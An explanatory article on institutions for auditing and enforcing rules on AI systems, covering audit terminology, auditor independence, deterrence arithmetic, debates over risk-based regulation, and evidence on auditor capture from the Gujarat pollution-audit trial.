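# Audit and enforcement institutions for AI systems

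## How audits and enforcement fit together

Audit and enforcement institutions for AI systems are the bodies and legal arrangements that make AI rules binding. Someone sets a rule, someone independent checks whether a company follows it, and someone with legal power acts on the findings. Many countries have such systems for company accounts, medicines, aircraft and food, and much of this oversight began only after a disaster. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recounts that approval before sale became compulsory for drugs only after the sulfanilamide poisonings of 1937 killed more than 100 people. Aviation oversight came about partly through industry support. Industry leaders championed the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought the airplane would never reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. The institutions for AI are new,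 and in most places some parts do not exist yet.

### What counts as an audit

An audit is a structured check of a system or organization against stated criteria, and it ends in a reported finding. The company or agency being audited is the auditee. In *Assessing AI*, a survey of the field for the Center for Democracy and Technology (a Washington nonprofit), Bogen (2025) found that practitioners use "audit", "evaluation" and "impact assessment" interchangeably, and warned that the terms risk losing their meaning.

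A hypothetical example shows how impact assessments, evaluations and audits differ. A bank wants to use software that scores loan applicants. Before launch, its staff write an impact assessment of whom the software might help or hurt, such as people with short credit histories. Then they run an evaluation to measure something about the software, such as how often it turns down applicants who would have repaid. An audit, unlike an evaluation, needs a pass mark or at least a criterion. If the law caps the gap in rejection rates between men and women, the auditor calculates the gap, compares it with the cap and reports the result.

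Certification is a formal statement that a product, person or organization has met a standard, and it often rests on an audit. Accreditation is an official body's confirmation that a certifier is competent to certify. The public seems to overestimate how common certification is. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) cites a British survey in which 53 percent of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools need a certificate before they reach the market. An inspection is a check by a public official who can use legal powers to enter, look around and demand records. The organization being checked can negotiate the scope of many audits but has much less say over an inspection.

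These activities overlap in practice, since an auditor may run new evaluations or only review the ones the company ran. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck, who works at the AI safety organization Redwood, argues that generating facts and analyzing evidence are different jobs that may call for different skills and perhaps different organizations. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is an example of the first, and judging whether the conclusion of a company's own risk report follows is an example of the second. Buck criticizes Brundage and colleagues for including both in their definition of an audit.

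An audit gives outsiders assurance, which is the degree of justified confidence they can have without being able to check for themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for the most capable AI systems, and judge the top two not yet feasible. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, while at the highest the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. "AI assurance" is also the name of the trade that sells checks on AI systems. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "assurance" for a broad, constructive review of how an organization builds a system, and keeps "audit" for a later and more punitive check on results.

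An accurate audit finding can also become misleading within weeks, because developers constantly change their systems. Financial auditors call a related problem the expectations gap. Much of the public thinks a clean audit guarantees that there is no fraud, but auditors promise less than that.

### First, second and third parties

In a first-party audit, the company checks itself. Its staff know the system best and can see all of it, but they answer to managers who may want to launch it. In a second-party audit, as older industries use the term, a customer checks a supplier. For example, a bank might test the claims of the firm that sold it scoring software. In a third-party audit, the auditor is independent of both the audited company and its customers.

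Writers on AI define second-party and third-party audits differently. Groves and colleagues count an auditor as second-party whenever it has a contract with the auditee, and use "third-party" only for reviewers without one. Kim and colleagues call an assessment third-party if the people doing it are outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. An outside firm that a developer hires and pays is therefore a second party under the first definition and a third party under the second. A reader who sees "independent third-party audit" in a company's announcement cannot tell from the phrase alone whether the company hired the auditor.

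Bogen treats independence as a spectrum and asks practical questions. Does the company decide which systems the auditor examines? Can it limit what the auditor asks, or keep the findings private? Does the auditor hope for more work from the same client? The last question leads to the dispute over who should pay auditors.

### From rule to redress

An audit cannot by itself force anyone to comply. Public authorities and courts enforce compliance by investigating, issuing orders, imposing fines or banning a product. Redress is the remedy that a person harmed by a system can obtain through a complaint or lawsuit. A working regime connects audits to both enforcement and redress through eight links.

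| Link | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A rule with checkable criteria | Auditors pick their own yardsticks, and the same system passes with one and fails with another. |
| A duty to undergo the audit | The companies with most to hide decline. |
| A qualified and independent auditor | An unskilled auditor misses the fault, and a dependent one has a reason to overlook it. |
| Access to evidence | The auditor can judge only what the company chose to show. |
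| A reported finding | Nobody outside the company learns of the fault. |
| An authority that receives the finding | The news reaches only people who have no power to act on it. |
| A sanction or an order | The company reads the bad finding and carries on. |
| Redress | The state may collect a fine while the people whom the system harmed get nothing. |

NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, described a shorter chain in its March 2024 *AI Accountability Policy Report*. Information from documents, disclosures and access supports independent evaluations, which feed into consequences such as liability and regulation. The eight-link version adds what has to exist before anyone gathers information, and it separates the penalty from the remedy.

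An auditor can have a clear question and the data to study it, and still not reach an answer that both sides accept. Bogen describes the case of Upstart, a lending company whose compliance with fair lending rules was reviewed by an outside monitor. The monitor examined whether Upstart could have used an equally accurate model with less disparate impact, meaning less of a skew in results against a protected group. The two reached an impasse over the legally required method, particularly how to treat statistical uncertainty.

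An outsider can also learn almost nothing from a criterion that is easy to check. One auditor complained to Groves and colleagues that a company could pass certain criteria in ISO 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI, with either very little work or an enormous amount. The auditor said they could "build a Walmart between the two". A separate dispute concerns how far rules should specify results and how far they should require companies to assess and reduce their own risks.

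There is some evidence that later steps in the process fail. Bogen cites research which found that companies often fail to act on bad results from their internal evaluations. Kim and colleagues write that audits of AI systems rarely lead to anyone being held accountable. They cite earlier work that partly blames auditors for examining a model's outputs and neglecting the organization around it. That may be right, but even good audits would rarely lead to accountability if no one had the authority to act on them, so the lack of accountability alone doesn't show which problem is the cause.

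Auditing and enforcement can be divided among several bodies. In financial auditing, private firms examine the accounts, while public authorities set the rules and enforce them with penalties. Brundage and colleagues propose the same division for AI. In other regimes, officials do the checking or a court appoints someone to do it.

### The deterrence calculation

Why should a company comply before anyone has caught it? Economists who study law enforcement start from the penalty a violator can expect on average:

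expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of sanction once detected × size of the sanction

Suppose the bank must test its loan software every year, and the tests cost $200,000. If it skips them, there is a 10 percent chance that the authority finds out, and then a 50 percent chance that it imposes the $1 million fine. The expected penalty is 0.10 × 0.50 × $1,000,000, or $50,000. A bank that cared only about money would therefore skip the tests and come out $150,000 ahead on average.

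The fine would have to exceed $4 million to change its decision if the chances of detection and sanction stayed the same. If the fine stayed at $1 million and the chance of sanction did not change, the chance of detection would have to rise above 40 percent. Making a sanction certain after detection would not be enough, because the expected penalty would be only $100,000. Mandatory audits mainly raise the chance of detection. An authority with staff and legal powers raises the chance of sanction, and the legislature usually sets the maximum fine.

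Raising the fine costs almost nothing, while auditors and investigators cost money, but a company cannot pay more than it has. Parkinson, in *Endogenous Deterrence Costs*, also objects to the standard theory because the three quantities are not independent, so adjusting one can change the others. For example, if officials hesitate to impose a ruinous fine, quadrupling it to $4 million might halve the chance that they use it. The expected penalty would then only double, to $100,000, which is half of what the bank saves.

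Violators also try to lower their chance of being detected, and heavier fines give them more reason to do so. Sanchirico argues in *Detection Avoidance* that theories of crime and regulation focus too much on how investigators uncover evidence and too little on how violators cover it up. Volkswagen is the standard example from engineering. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that many of its diesel cars carried software that made emissions look lower during tests.

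Audits deter violations less if they sometimes wrongly find that compliant companies broke the rules, because complying then carries an expected penalty too. If that penalty is $20,000 for the bank, violating adds only $30,000 to its expected penalty, rather than $50,000.

The formula also leaves out consequences that can matter more than the fine, such as an order to stop using the system. Suppose the authority can take the loan software out of use for long enough to cost the bank $5 million. At the original odds, the expected loss, including the fine, is then $300,000, and the tests become the cheaper choice.

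Audits can also put pressure on companies through their reputations. The Gender Shades study compared how often commercial systems misjudged people's gender from photographs, broken down by skin tone and gender. According to Bogen, the researchers credit that approach with getting three major providers to reduce the gaps substantially. This is the researchers' own assessment, but publishing the results, rather than a fine, seems to have prompted the changes.

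Some firms comply because they think they should. Some of the practitioners in *Going pro?* spoke of wanting a clean conscience, though overall they rated such motives weaker than regulation or the market. Other firms do not know that their system breaks the rule. For them, an audit is useful because it identifies the violation, and the size of the penalty hardly matters.

### Who audits AI systems today

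*Going pro?* is one of the few studies based on interviews with the people who do this work. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology spoke to 15 practitioners and experts between November 2024 and February 2025. The interviewees came from firms that audit algorithms, groups that test AI models, standards bodies, and organizations that train or certify auditors. Those who agreed to be named included people from the audit firms Babl AI, Eticas and ORCAA, and from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models.

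The interviewees agreed that the purpose is to establish whether a system and the claims about it deserve trust, but Groves and colleagues could find no coherent set of activities that all of them would call AI assurance. People with a background in financial services wanted to keep "audit" for checks with defined standards and consequences, while others found the word useful with clients. Nearly everyone named the same three kinds of knowledge (technical, legal, and risk management), and most thought that only a team could have all three. Methods for older predictive software, such as tests for bias, are fairly settled, but methods for generative systems are not, partly because the same prompt can give different answers.

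Nobody yet decides who may call themselves an AI auditor. Several organizations, including Babl AI, ForHumanity and the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, run their own training and certificates. Several of the 15 people Groves and colleagues interviewed proposed their own employers when asked who should set the standards or certify the profession. The sample is small, the interviewees have a commercial interest in the answer, and Groves and colleagues themselves call their evidence partial.

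Britain already has more than 500 companies offering AI assurance goods or services, about 80 of them specialists, according to one estimate in the study. Demand has lagged behind supply, especially for third-party work. Interviewees expected growth to come mainly from regulation and the market, but most doubted that regulation would contribute much soon, given the political turn toward deregulation. One wanted yearly audits to become mandatory in 2027, reasoning that companies prepare when they know someone will check their work every year.

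Audit arrangements were even more limited at the companies that train the most capable models when Brundage and colleagues surveyed them in December 2025. Participation was voluntary, and only a few developers took part. Most outside evaluators had the same access as any paying user, though how much access an auditor needs depends on the question the audit is meant to answer. Contracts were confidential and written case by case, and public reports sometimes did not name the evaluators.

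## Risk-based regulation and the case for enforceable rules

An auditor's findings depend on the rule behind the audit. The auditor of the bank's loan software had a legal cap to compare the results with. If the law had only required the bank to identify and reduce its risks, the auditor might have had to report that the bank complied, however wide the gap between men and women remained. Lawmakers have mostly required AI companies to manage risks. Critics want more substantive standards, which are rules about what a system must or must not do, and authorities that can enforce them.

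### Three meanings of "risk-based"

People use "risk-based regulation" for three different practices: tiering, self-assessment and targeted inspection. One law can contain all of them.

Tiering sorts systems into classes with different duties. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some practices and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring. It requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, and it leaves most other software alone.

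Self-assessment requires a company to look for harms its own system could cause and reduce them. Companies usually document this work in an impact assessment. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, requires one when a company plans to process personal data in high-risk ways. In January 2023 NIST, the US standards agency, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks over a system's whole life, from data collection to monitoring after release.

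Targeted inspection is a way for an authority to decide which companies to inspect first. An agency with 20 inspectors and 5,000 companies to watch cannot visit them all, so it scores each company by how likely it is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, and starts with the highest scores. *Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) traces this model to the Hampton Report of 2005, a British review of inspection and enforcement, from which it spread to other countries.

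Critics of risk-based regulation rarely object to targeted inspection, because every authority has to decide where to look first. They mainly object to companies' self-assessment replacing limits set by law. Some also object to tiering, because a system that officials wrongly place in a low tier escapes scrutiny. Debates go wrong when the two sides use "risk-based" to mean different things. For example, defenders may point out that inspectors are scarce, which supports targeted inspection but does not address the objection that companies are judging their own products.

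### Kaminski's critique

Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, had recommended some of these tools before criticizing them, and the article gives reasons to use them. Lawsuits handle many AI harms badly. A rejected applicant may never learn that software caused the rejection. The programmer may not have foreseen the error, expert evidence is expensive, and a small loss to each of 100,000 people gives none of them much reason to sue. Rules that apply before release can change a system's design for everyone, without anyone having to prove who caused a particular harm.

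Kaminski argues that treating harms as risks is a choice, not a neutral description. Unlike a harm that has already happened to somebody, a risk lies in the future, and analysts estimate it for a whole population, preferably in numbers. The word "risk" also implies a tradeoff, since people take risks to gain some benefit.

One of Kaminski's cases is an algorithm that US health systems and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. In 2019 researchers reported in *Science* that it used patients' predicted costs to estimate their health needs. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the algorithm underestimated how sick Black patients were. This error cut the number of Black patients it identified for the program by more than half. A lawyer could argue that each patient who missed out was wronged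 individually, but the researchers treated the error as a flaw to fix by predicting a better measure of need than cost.

Repair was probably the right response in that case, because a corrected program would give sick people more care. NarxCare, software that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, supports Kaminski's argument better. The patients it marks as "doctor shoppers" are often people with cancer who have to see several specialists. Doctors formally make the final decision, but most states require them to consult the prescription databases and screening tools or risk losing their licenses. Few people seriously propose ending prescription monitoring programs, even though the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva, whom Kaminski cites, found no scientific indication that they reduce overdose deaths or improve patients' outcomes.

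Kaminski calls this habit of repairing a technology without asking whether to use it at all "techno-correctionist", a term coined by the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin. The habit is part of what the article calls the policy baggage of risk regulation, the problems other fields have already had with it. Another of these problems is measurement. Regulators can measure a toxin in drinking water, but they have no agreed unit for dignity or fairness, and they tend to leave out harms they can't quantify. The US nuclear regulator, for example, refused to consider terrorist attacks because it could not quantify their likelihood.

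Numbers can also hide political decisions. When US regulators had to turn animal tests of food chemicals into limits for people, they chose a factor of 100 by judgment rather than from laboratory results. Wendy Wagner, another legal scholar, uses the term "science charade" for policy choices that experts present as technical ones. With AI, somebody has to choose a measure of fairness. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, list other such choices, including how to combine different harms into one figure and how much risk to accept. They worry that these choices will lack democratic legitimacy, because the AI Act leaves many of them to companies and private standards bodies. Griffin (2025), in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, describes similar vagueness in the EU's rules for large online platforms,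 which must manage risks to things like "civic discourse".

The public has little say in risk-based regulation. Under the GDPR, companies need to consult the people affected only "where appropriate", a survey can be enough, and companies don't have to publish their impact assessments. An assessment also doesn't compensate anyone if it fails to prevent harm. Lawsuits over injuries can, and they also show regulators where their rules fall short. Kaminski fears that without this feedback the rules will either stay the same or adapt through close cooperation with industry, which may then capture the regulator.

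Some of these problems come with any risk regulation, but lawmakers have added to them by choosing only the lighter tools. Risk regulation, in Kaminski's broad sense, also includes very strict measures. The Delaney Clause of 1958, for instance, banned any food additive in the United States that research showed might cause cancer. Other examples are recalls and the licensing of medicines. Kaminski compares five AI texts with this full range of tools: the GDPR, the 2021 draft of the AI Act, the NIST framework, the Algorithmic Accountability Act proposed in the US Congress, and a Washington State bill.

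All five rely on some form of risk assessment, and none creates a true licensing system. Only three allow for banning any use, and two give people a right to contest a decision. Hardly any call for emergency shutdown switches or set a point at which a company must turn its system off. They also focus more on procedure than on acceptable results. The EU draft left much of the substance to private standards bodies, the two bills left it to later rulemaking, and NIST said that setting risk thresholds was not its role.

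The comparison is now partly out of date. The draft AI Act, for example, contained no individual rights, but the final version gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them. Most makers of high-risk systems, however, still carry out their own conformity assessment, the check that a product meets legal requirements before sale.

### Four models under one name

Lawmakers also disagree, often without saying so, about what risk regulation is for. Kaminski distinguishes four models.

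| Model | Where it comes from | What it is for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative risk assessment | US federal agencies, 1960s to 1980s | An agency measures a harm and weighs costs against benefits before it regulates. | Harms without numbers count for little. |
| Democratic oversight | The US National Environmental Policy Act | The public sees an assessment, and can object, before a project starts. | The assessment happens once and sets no limit on the outcome. |
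| Allocation by risk | The Hampton Report | An authority sends inspectors where it expects the most harm. | Wrongly scored companies escape attention. |
| Enterprise risk management | Corporate practice, and NIST's guidance | A company keeps finding and reducing its own risks. | Outsiders may never see the results. |

The same document can belong to several models, which causes confusion. Campaigners who ask for an impact assessment usually want something the public can read and dispute. A company's risk managers want a frank internal paper, and they fear that staff will write less frankly if outsiders will read it. Both groups can support a law that requires "impact assessments" and discover only afterwards that they wanted different things.

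Kaminski finds that AI law mostly follows enterprise risk management or a light version of allocation by risk, and doubts that companies will reduce risks on the public's behalf unless a third party holds them to account. The evidence for this doubt comes from legal texts and the history of other fields, not from measured results under AI laws, most of which did not exist in 2023. Kaminski still recommends that regulators keep risk regulation, but use more of its tools and add individual rights and liability.

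### Uses that some would forbid outright

The digital rights organization Access Now made a more radical objection before the European Commission published its draft in April 2021. Access Now's *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* argues that risk assessment suits a company judging dangers to its own operations, but not dangers to other people's fundamental rights, which nobody may trade against a company's interests. The company would also gain from playing down the danger, since a low estimate lets it sell the product.

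The article still calls for independent experts and regulators to assess the human rights impact of every AI application, before release and regularly afterwards. Anyone who wants to build or use a system would have to show that it does not violate human rights. But Access Now wants to ban some uses, such as remotely identifying people by their faces or bodies, because no safeguard can make them compatible with human rights. It called for such "red lines" together with 61 other organizations.

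Leufer and Hidvegi (2024), in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, apply the argument to the AI Act. They contrast it with the GDPR, which gives people rights over their data and requires companies to protect those rights. They argue that moving away from this approach weakens the Act's protection of human rights, and that other countries may copy the weakness because they often model their laws on the EU's. Leufer works at Access Now and Hidvegi led its work on AI for years, so this is not a second, independent opinion.

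Some defenders of risk-based regulation agree with part of the objection. In *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, for example, the law professor Martin Ebers (2024) accepts that a risk-based approach is a poor fit for fundamental rights, because an act either violates a right or does not, while risk comes in degrees. An analysis that averages across society can also approve a system that does grave harm to a few people if enough others benefit.

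Someone still has to decide what a right requires in a particular case. Orwat and colleagues show that dignity, privacy and equal treatment can be interpreted in many ways, and they describe the GDPR itself as a compromise between rights and other interests. In practice, then, only some rights are non-negotiable. The rights argument is most convincing for a short list of practices that would be wrong even if they worked perfectly. Tiered regulation can include such a list, and the AI Act's top tier bans certain kinds of social scoring and, under some conditions, remote biometric identification. The remaining disagreement is over which uses belong on the list and how many exceptions the police should get.

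### Audits without legal limits

Some critics make the same complaint about audits as about self-assessment. In *Against AI Half Measures* (Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, 2025), US specialists in technology law describe four popular policies as half measures: transparency, technical improvements such as reducing bias, voluntary ethics codes, and giving individuals control over their data. They consider audits, assessments and certificates necessary, but say that companies have repeatedly turned such procedures into box-checking. In 2023 NTIA asked the public whether accountability practices could have a meaningful impact without legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds, and Hartzog and colleagues argue that they could not.

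Hartzog and colleagues' argument about bias shows why a successful audit may not help. Suppose an auditor finds that a face recognition system misidentifies Black women more often than white men, and the company corrects the fault and passes the next audit. The correction helps with the concern that innocent people will come under suspicion, but it worsens the concern that police can follow anyone through a city, because the improved system is more useful for that purpose. Hartzog and colleagues conclude that accurate systems are, if anything, more dangerous. They add that guardrails can lend legitimacy to a practice, citing a 2024 Maryland law that limits police use of face recognition but also confirms that police may use it.

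Their remedies start with bans, including on emotion recognition, predictive policing, and fully automated hiring and firing. They also propose a duty of loyalty, which would forbid companies to use people's data or design products against those people's interests, and a duty of care to prevent harm. To enforce these duties, they want well-funded regulators, a right for individuals to sue, and personal consequences for executives. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already imposed such consequences. After data security failures at Drizly, an online alcohol marketplace, it placed continuing obligations on the chief executive as well as the company.

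The AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the technology industry, objects in *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023) to how quickly audit-centered approaches are entering regulation. It warns that audits "run the risk of entrenching power within the tech industry," distract from more structural responses, and place the main burden of holding companies to account on those with the fewest resources.

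Audits could entrench the companies they examine in several ways. A yearly audit that costs $500,000 is a small expense for the largest developers but a serious one for a new competitor. Big companies can also supply the experts who write the criteria, and they can show a clean finding to legislators who are considering a ban. These mechanisms are plausible, but their effects have not been measured, and much depends on who chooses the auditor and the criteria. Gender Shades was an outside study that embarrassed the companies it examined, which had not ordered it. The AI Now Institute does not oppose scrutiny in general. In September 2026 its co-executive director, Amba Kak, called for a structure that "doesn't rely on this industry's permission to do its job".

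### The defense, and the critics' replies

Defenders of tiering usually argue that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk. A tool that removes duplicate records does not need the same scrutiny as one that helps decide who goes to prison, and treating them alike would waste money and discourage useful products. Ebers supports this principle but complains that the AI Act does not follow it. A tool for finding duplicates can be classified as high-risk just because someone uses it in a listed field, and its maker must then show that an exception applies. The Act also does not cover military systems.

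Ebers also objects that the Act does not properly account for benefits. EU law on medical devices allows a manufacturer to justify a risk if the benefits outweigh it. A diagnostic system that nobody can fully explain might therefore be acceptable if it is much more accurate than one that doctors can understand. It is unclear whether the AI Act allows the same justification. Ebers wants the European Commission to weigh benefits separately, and to use its powers to revise the high-risk list based on evidence.

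Ebers writes that some of the boundaries the Act draws have political origins. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to Ebers, France and Germany lobbied to keep their start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below the threshold, and smaller models can be just as risky. That last point could justify stricter rules as easily as looser ones. The paper received support from CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, though Ebers states that the research was independent.

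Better evidence would improve the tiers, but it cannot settle where the boundaries between them belong. A study can show that a system wrongly accuses 1 person in 100, but regulators must still judge whether that rate is acceptable. Vargas and De Gregorio, in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation* (2026), describe how EU digital law has moved from measuring risk by scientific evidence toward measuring it by constitutional values, such as fundamental rights and democracy. If they are right, Ebers is asking for a scientific method in an area where much of the disagreement is about values.

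Limited public capacity is a stronger argument for targeted inspection than for self-assessment. Officials cannot test every system, and companies know their own products best. But someone still has to read the companies' assessments and judge whether their measures were adequate, which can take longer than checking whether a company broke a flat prohibition. Hartzog and colleagues would also let private lawsuits handle some of the enforcement.

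The best argument for self-assessment is uncertainty. Legislators can forbid only the harms they have thought of, while AI systems fail in ways that nobody predicted. A company that must keep searching for problems may find new ones before anyone has written a rule about them. Individual rights do not fill this gap well. As Orwat and colleagues point out, people often cannot tell that an algorithm has treated them unfairly, so a law that relies on their complaints will miss many cases. Kaminski argues that uncertainty can equally justify caution. Complex systems sometimes produce rare and very large failures, and years of ordinary operation reveal little about them. A regulator could license a system only for certain conditions and withdraw the license if the company uses it outside them.

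Defenders also say that fixed rules become outdated quickly. Hartzog and colleagues accept this for rules about a particular technology but not for broad legal standards. The FTC has used its old prohibition on unfair and deceptive practices against false advertising, misleading privacy policies and weak data security, some of which the drafters could not have imagined. However, an auditor cannot easily test a system for "unfairness", and companies may learn what the word means only when the authority brings a case. Broad standards are therefore better suited to enforcement after something has gone wrong than to a yearly audit.

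### A welfare-fraud score under two laws

A hypothetical example shows how the type of rule can matter. A city pays benefits to 50,000 households, 1,000 of which are committing fraud. It buys software that scores every household, and each year it investigates the 2,000 with the highest scores, stopping their payments for six weeks in the meantime. The investigations find 600 cases of fraud, worth $5,000 each. The other 1,400 households are innocent.

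Immigrant families make up 10,000 of the households and commit fraud at the same rate as everyone else, but they account for 700 of the 1,400 innocent households on the list. The list includes about 7.1 percent of innocent immigrant families, compared with 1.8 percent of other innocent households, so innocent immigrant families are four times as likely to lose six weeks' income.

Suppose first that the law requires the city to identify foreseeable risks and take reasonable measures against them. City staff and the software company write an assessment and notice the gap. They remove a field that penalizes short address histories, retrain the software and have a caseworker look at every case before payments stop. The share of innocent immigrant families on the list falls to 5 percent, and the share of other innocent households rises slightly, to 2 percent. Each year, 1,274 innocent households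 still lose their payments. The city writes that the software uncovers $3 million of fraud a year and that the city accepts the remaining risk.

An auditor would probably find that the city complied, because the city looked for risks, found an important one and reduced it. The caseworkers may not add much protection, because a caseworker who clears a household that later turns out to be cheating will get the blame. Doctors face similar pressure to follow NarxCare. A family could argue in court that the measures were not reasonable, but only if it learned that a score existed.

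Now suppose the law contains two fixed rules. The city may not stop payments until a caseworker has found evidence of fraud other than the score. The software may not select innocent members of any protected group at more than 1.25 times the rate for everyone else. An inspector can demand the files and order the city to switch the software off. Families who wrongly lose payments get the money back with compensation.

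Under this law, the same improved software fails. The inspector compares 5 percent with 2 percent, gets a ratio of 2.5 and orders the city to stop using the software. Until the inspector arrives, the rule on payments limits the harm, because the 1,274 innocent households face an unpleasant investigation but keep their income. But if the city then investigates 2,000 households at random, it will find about 40 cases of fraud rather than 600 and miss $2.8 million worth each year.

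The fixed rules also have gaps. The city could satisfy the 1.25 limit by adding more of the other households to the list. If it selected 4 percent of them instead of 2, the ratio would be legal, but the number of innocent households under investigation would rise from 1,274 to 2,058. The law would also need to cap total errors.

The limit would also miss a problem that its drafters never considered. Suppose the software company starts using electricity records, assuming that low consumption means nobody lives at the address. The software then selects long-distance truck drivers, who are away for weeks. They are not a protected group, so the inspector's calculation shows nothing wrong. Staff doing a careful self-assessment might have asked who else uses little electricity and found the problem before launch.

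Both laws assume that the city may score welfare recipients. Access Now and its allies proposed banning certain systems, including those that restrict access to social security in a discriminatory way. Under such a ban, the city could not have launched its software without first showing that the software did not discriminate.

### Combining the two

Both sides allow for a mix of approaches. Kaminski wants to add to risk regulation, Hartzog and colleagues call transparency and technical fixes "stackable", and Ebers accepts that risk-based regulation usually needs other rules alongside it. In the invented city, tiering could identify welfare scoring as a use that needs fixed limits. The city would still have to search for harms that the limits do not cover. It would send its assessment to the inspector, who could use it to decide which cities to visit first. Legislators could write new limits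 when the same problem turned up in several places.

Combining assessments with fixed rules can fail if a company can use a finished assessment as a defense against the rule. A Connecticut bill that passed the state senate in 2024, but died under threat of a veto, would have required companies to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. A company that completed the required assessments, notices and other procedures would have been presumed to have taken such care. Others could have challenged that presumption, but they would have had to obtain evidence first. Hartzog and colleagues praise the bill's duty of care, but the presumption would have moved much of the argument back to whether the company had completed the required procedures.

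Sharing assessments with an inspector also brings back the conflict between frankness and publicity, because the city's staff may stop writing down their doubts if they expect them to appear in an enforcement case. The Algorithmic Accountability Act offered a compromise. Companies would have sent the FTC summaries of their assessments, and the FTC would have published selected parts in a database, while the full versions stayed private. An inspector who could demand the underlying files would depend less on what staff chose to write.

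## Who pays the auditor and who checks the auditor's work

Most audit systems rely on private auditors, and in most of them the auditee chooses and pays the auditor. This creates a conflict of interest, because the auditor is supposed to report faults, but an auditee who dislikes the report can hire someone else the next year.

The deterrence calculation applies to auditors too. Suppose the auditor of the bank's loan software makes a profit of $50,000 a year from the bank and expects to keep it as a client for five more years. If failing the software would end the relationship, an honest report costs the auditor $250,000. A false pass has a 2 percent chance of being discovered, in which case the auditor would lose a certificate worth $5 million in future business. The expected penalty is only $100,000, so the auditor makes more money by passing the software. If an authority rechecked 20 percent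 of audits and caught every false pass among them, the expected penalty would rise to $1 million. If the authority also chose the auditor, the bank could not switch to another one, and an honest report would no longer cost the auditor $250,000.

Auditor capture occurs when an auditor comes to serve the auditee's interests. This can happen without the auditor deciding to lie, for instance by settling each borderline question in the client's favor. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) collects evidence of capture from many industries. Car owners are less likely to return to an emissions testing station that failed their car, and stations with more opportunities to sell those owners other services pass more cars that exceed the limits. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, monitors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before.

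### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 its High Court ordered highly polluting plants to hire certified auditors because government inspections seemed to be failing. The auditors measured pollution three times a year and sent their reports to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

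Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random 233 of them entered the new system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed in the old one. The new system made four changes:

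- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool, rather than the plant, paid the auditor.
- The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

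Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated measurements at some plants in the old system. Auditors had reported 93 percent of plants as within the legal limit for soot and other particles from boiler chimneys, but 59 percent of the repeat readings were above it. Auditors had placed 73 percent of plants at 75 to 100 percent of the limit, a range that shows compliance without looking suspiciously good. Only 19 percent of the repeat readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant.

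The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come just from attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors placed 39 percent of plants just inside the particle limit, compared with 14 percent in the repeat readings.

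Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

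The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the worst polluters did most of the cleaning up. This matches how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10 percent of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Honest audits seem to have worked because the regulator was already willing to severely penalize the plants they exposed.

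### Why the trial does not isolate one cause

The sample was too small to test the parts of the new system separately, so every plant in it got the whole package and the trial did not measure how much each part contributed. Some parts would probably fail alone. If nobody rechecked the readings, an auditor could keep a higher fee or share it with the plant. Rechecks would be weaker if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

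When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, reported pollution in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. The bonus probably made auditors more accurate, but the researchers did not assign it at random, and something else might have changed at the same time.

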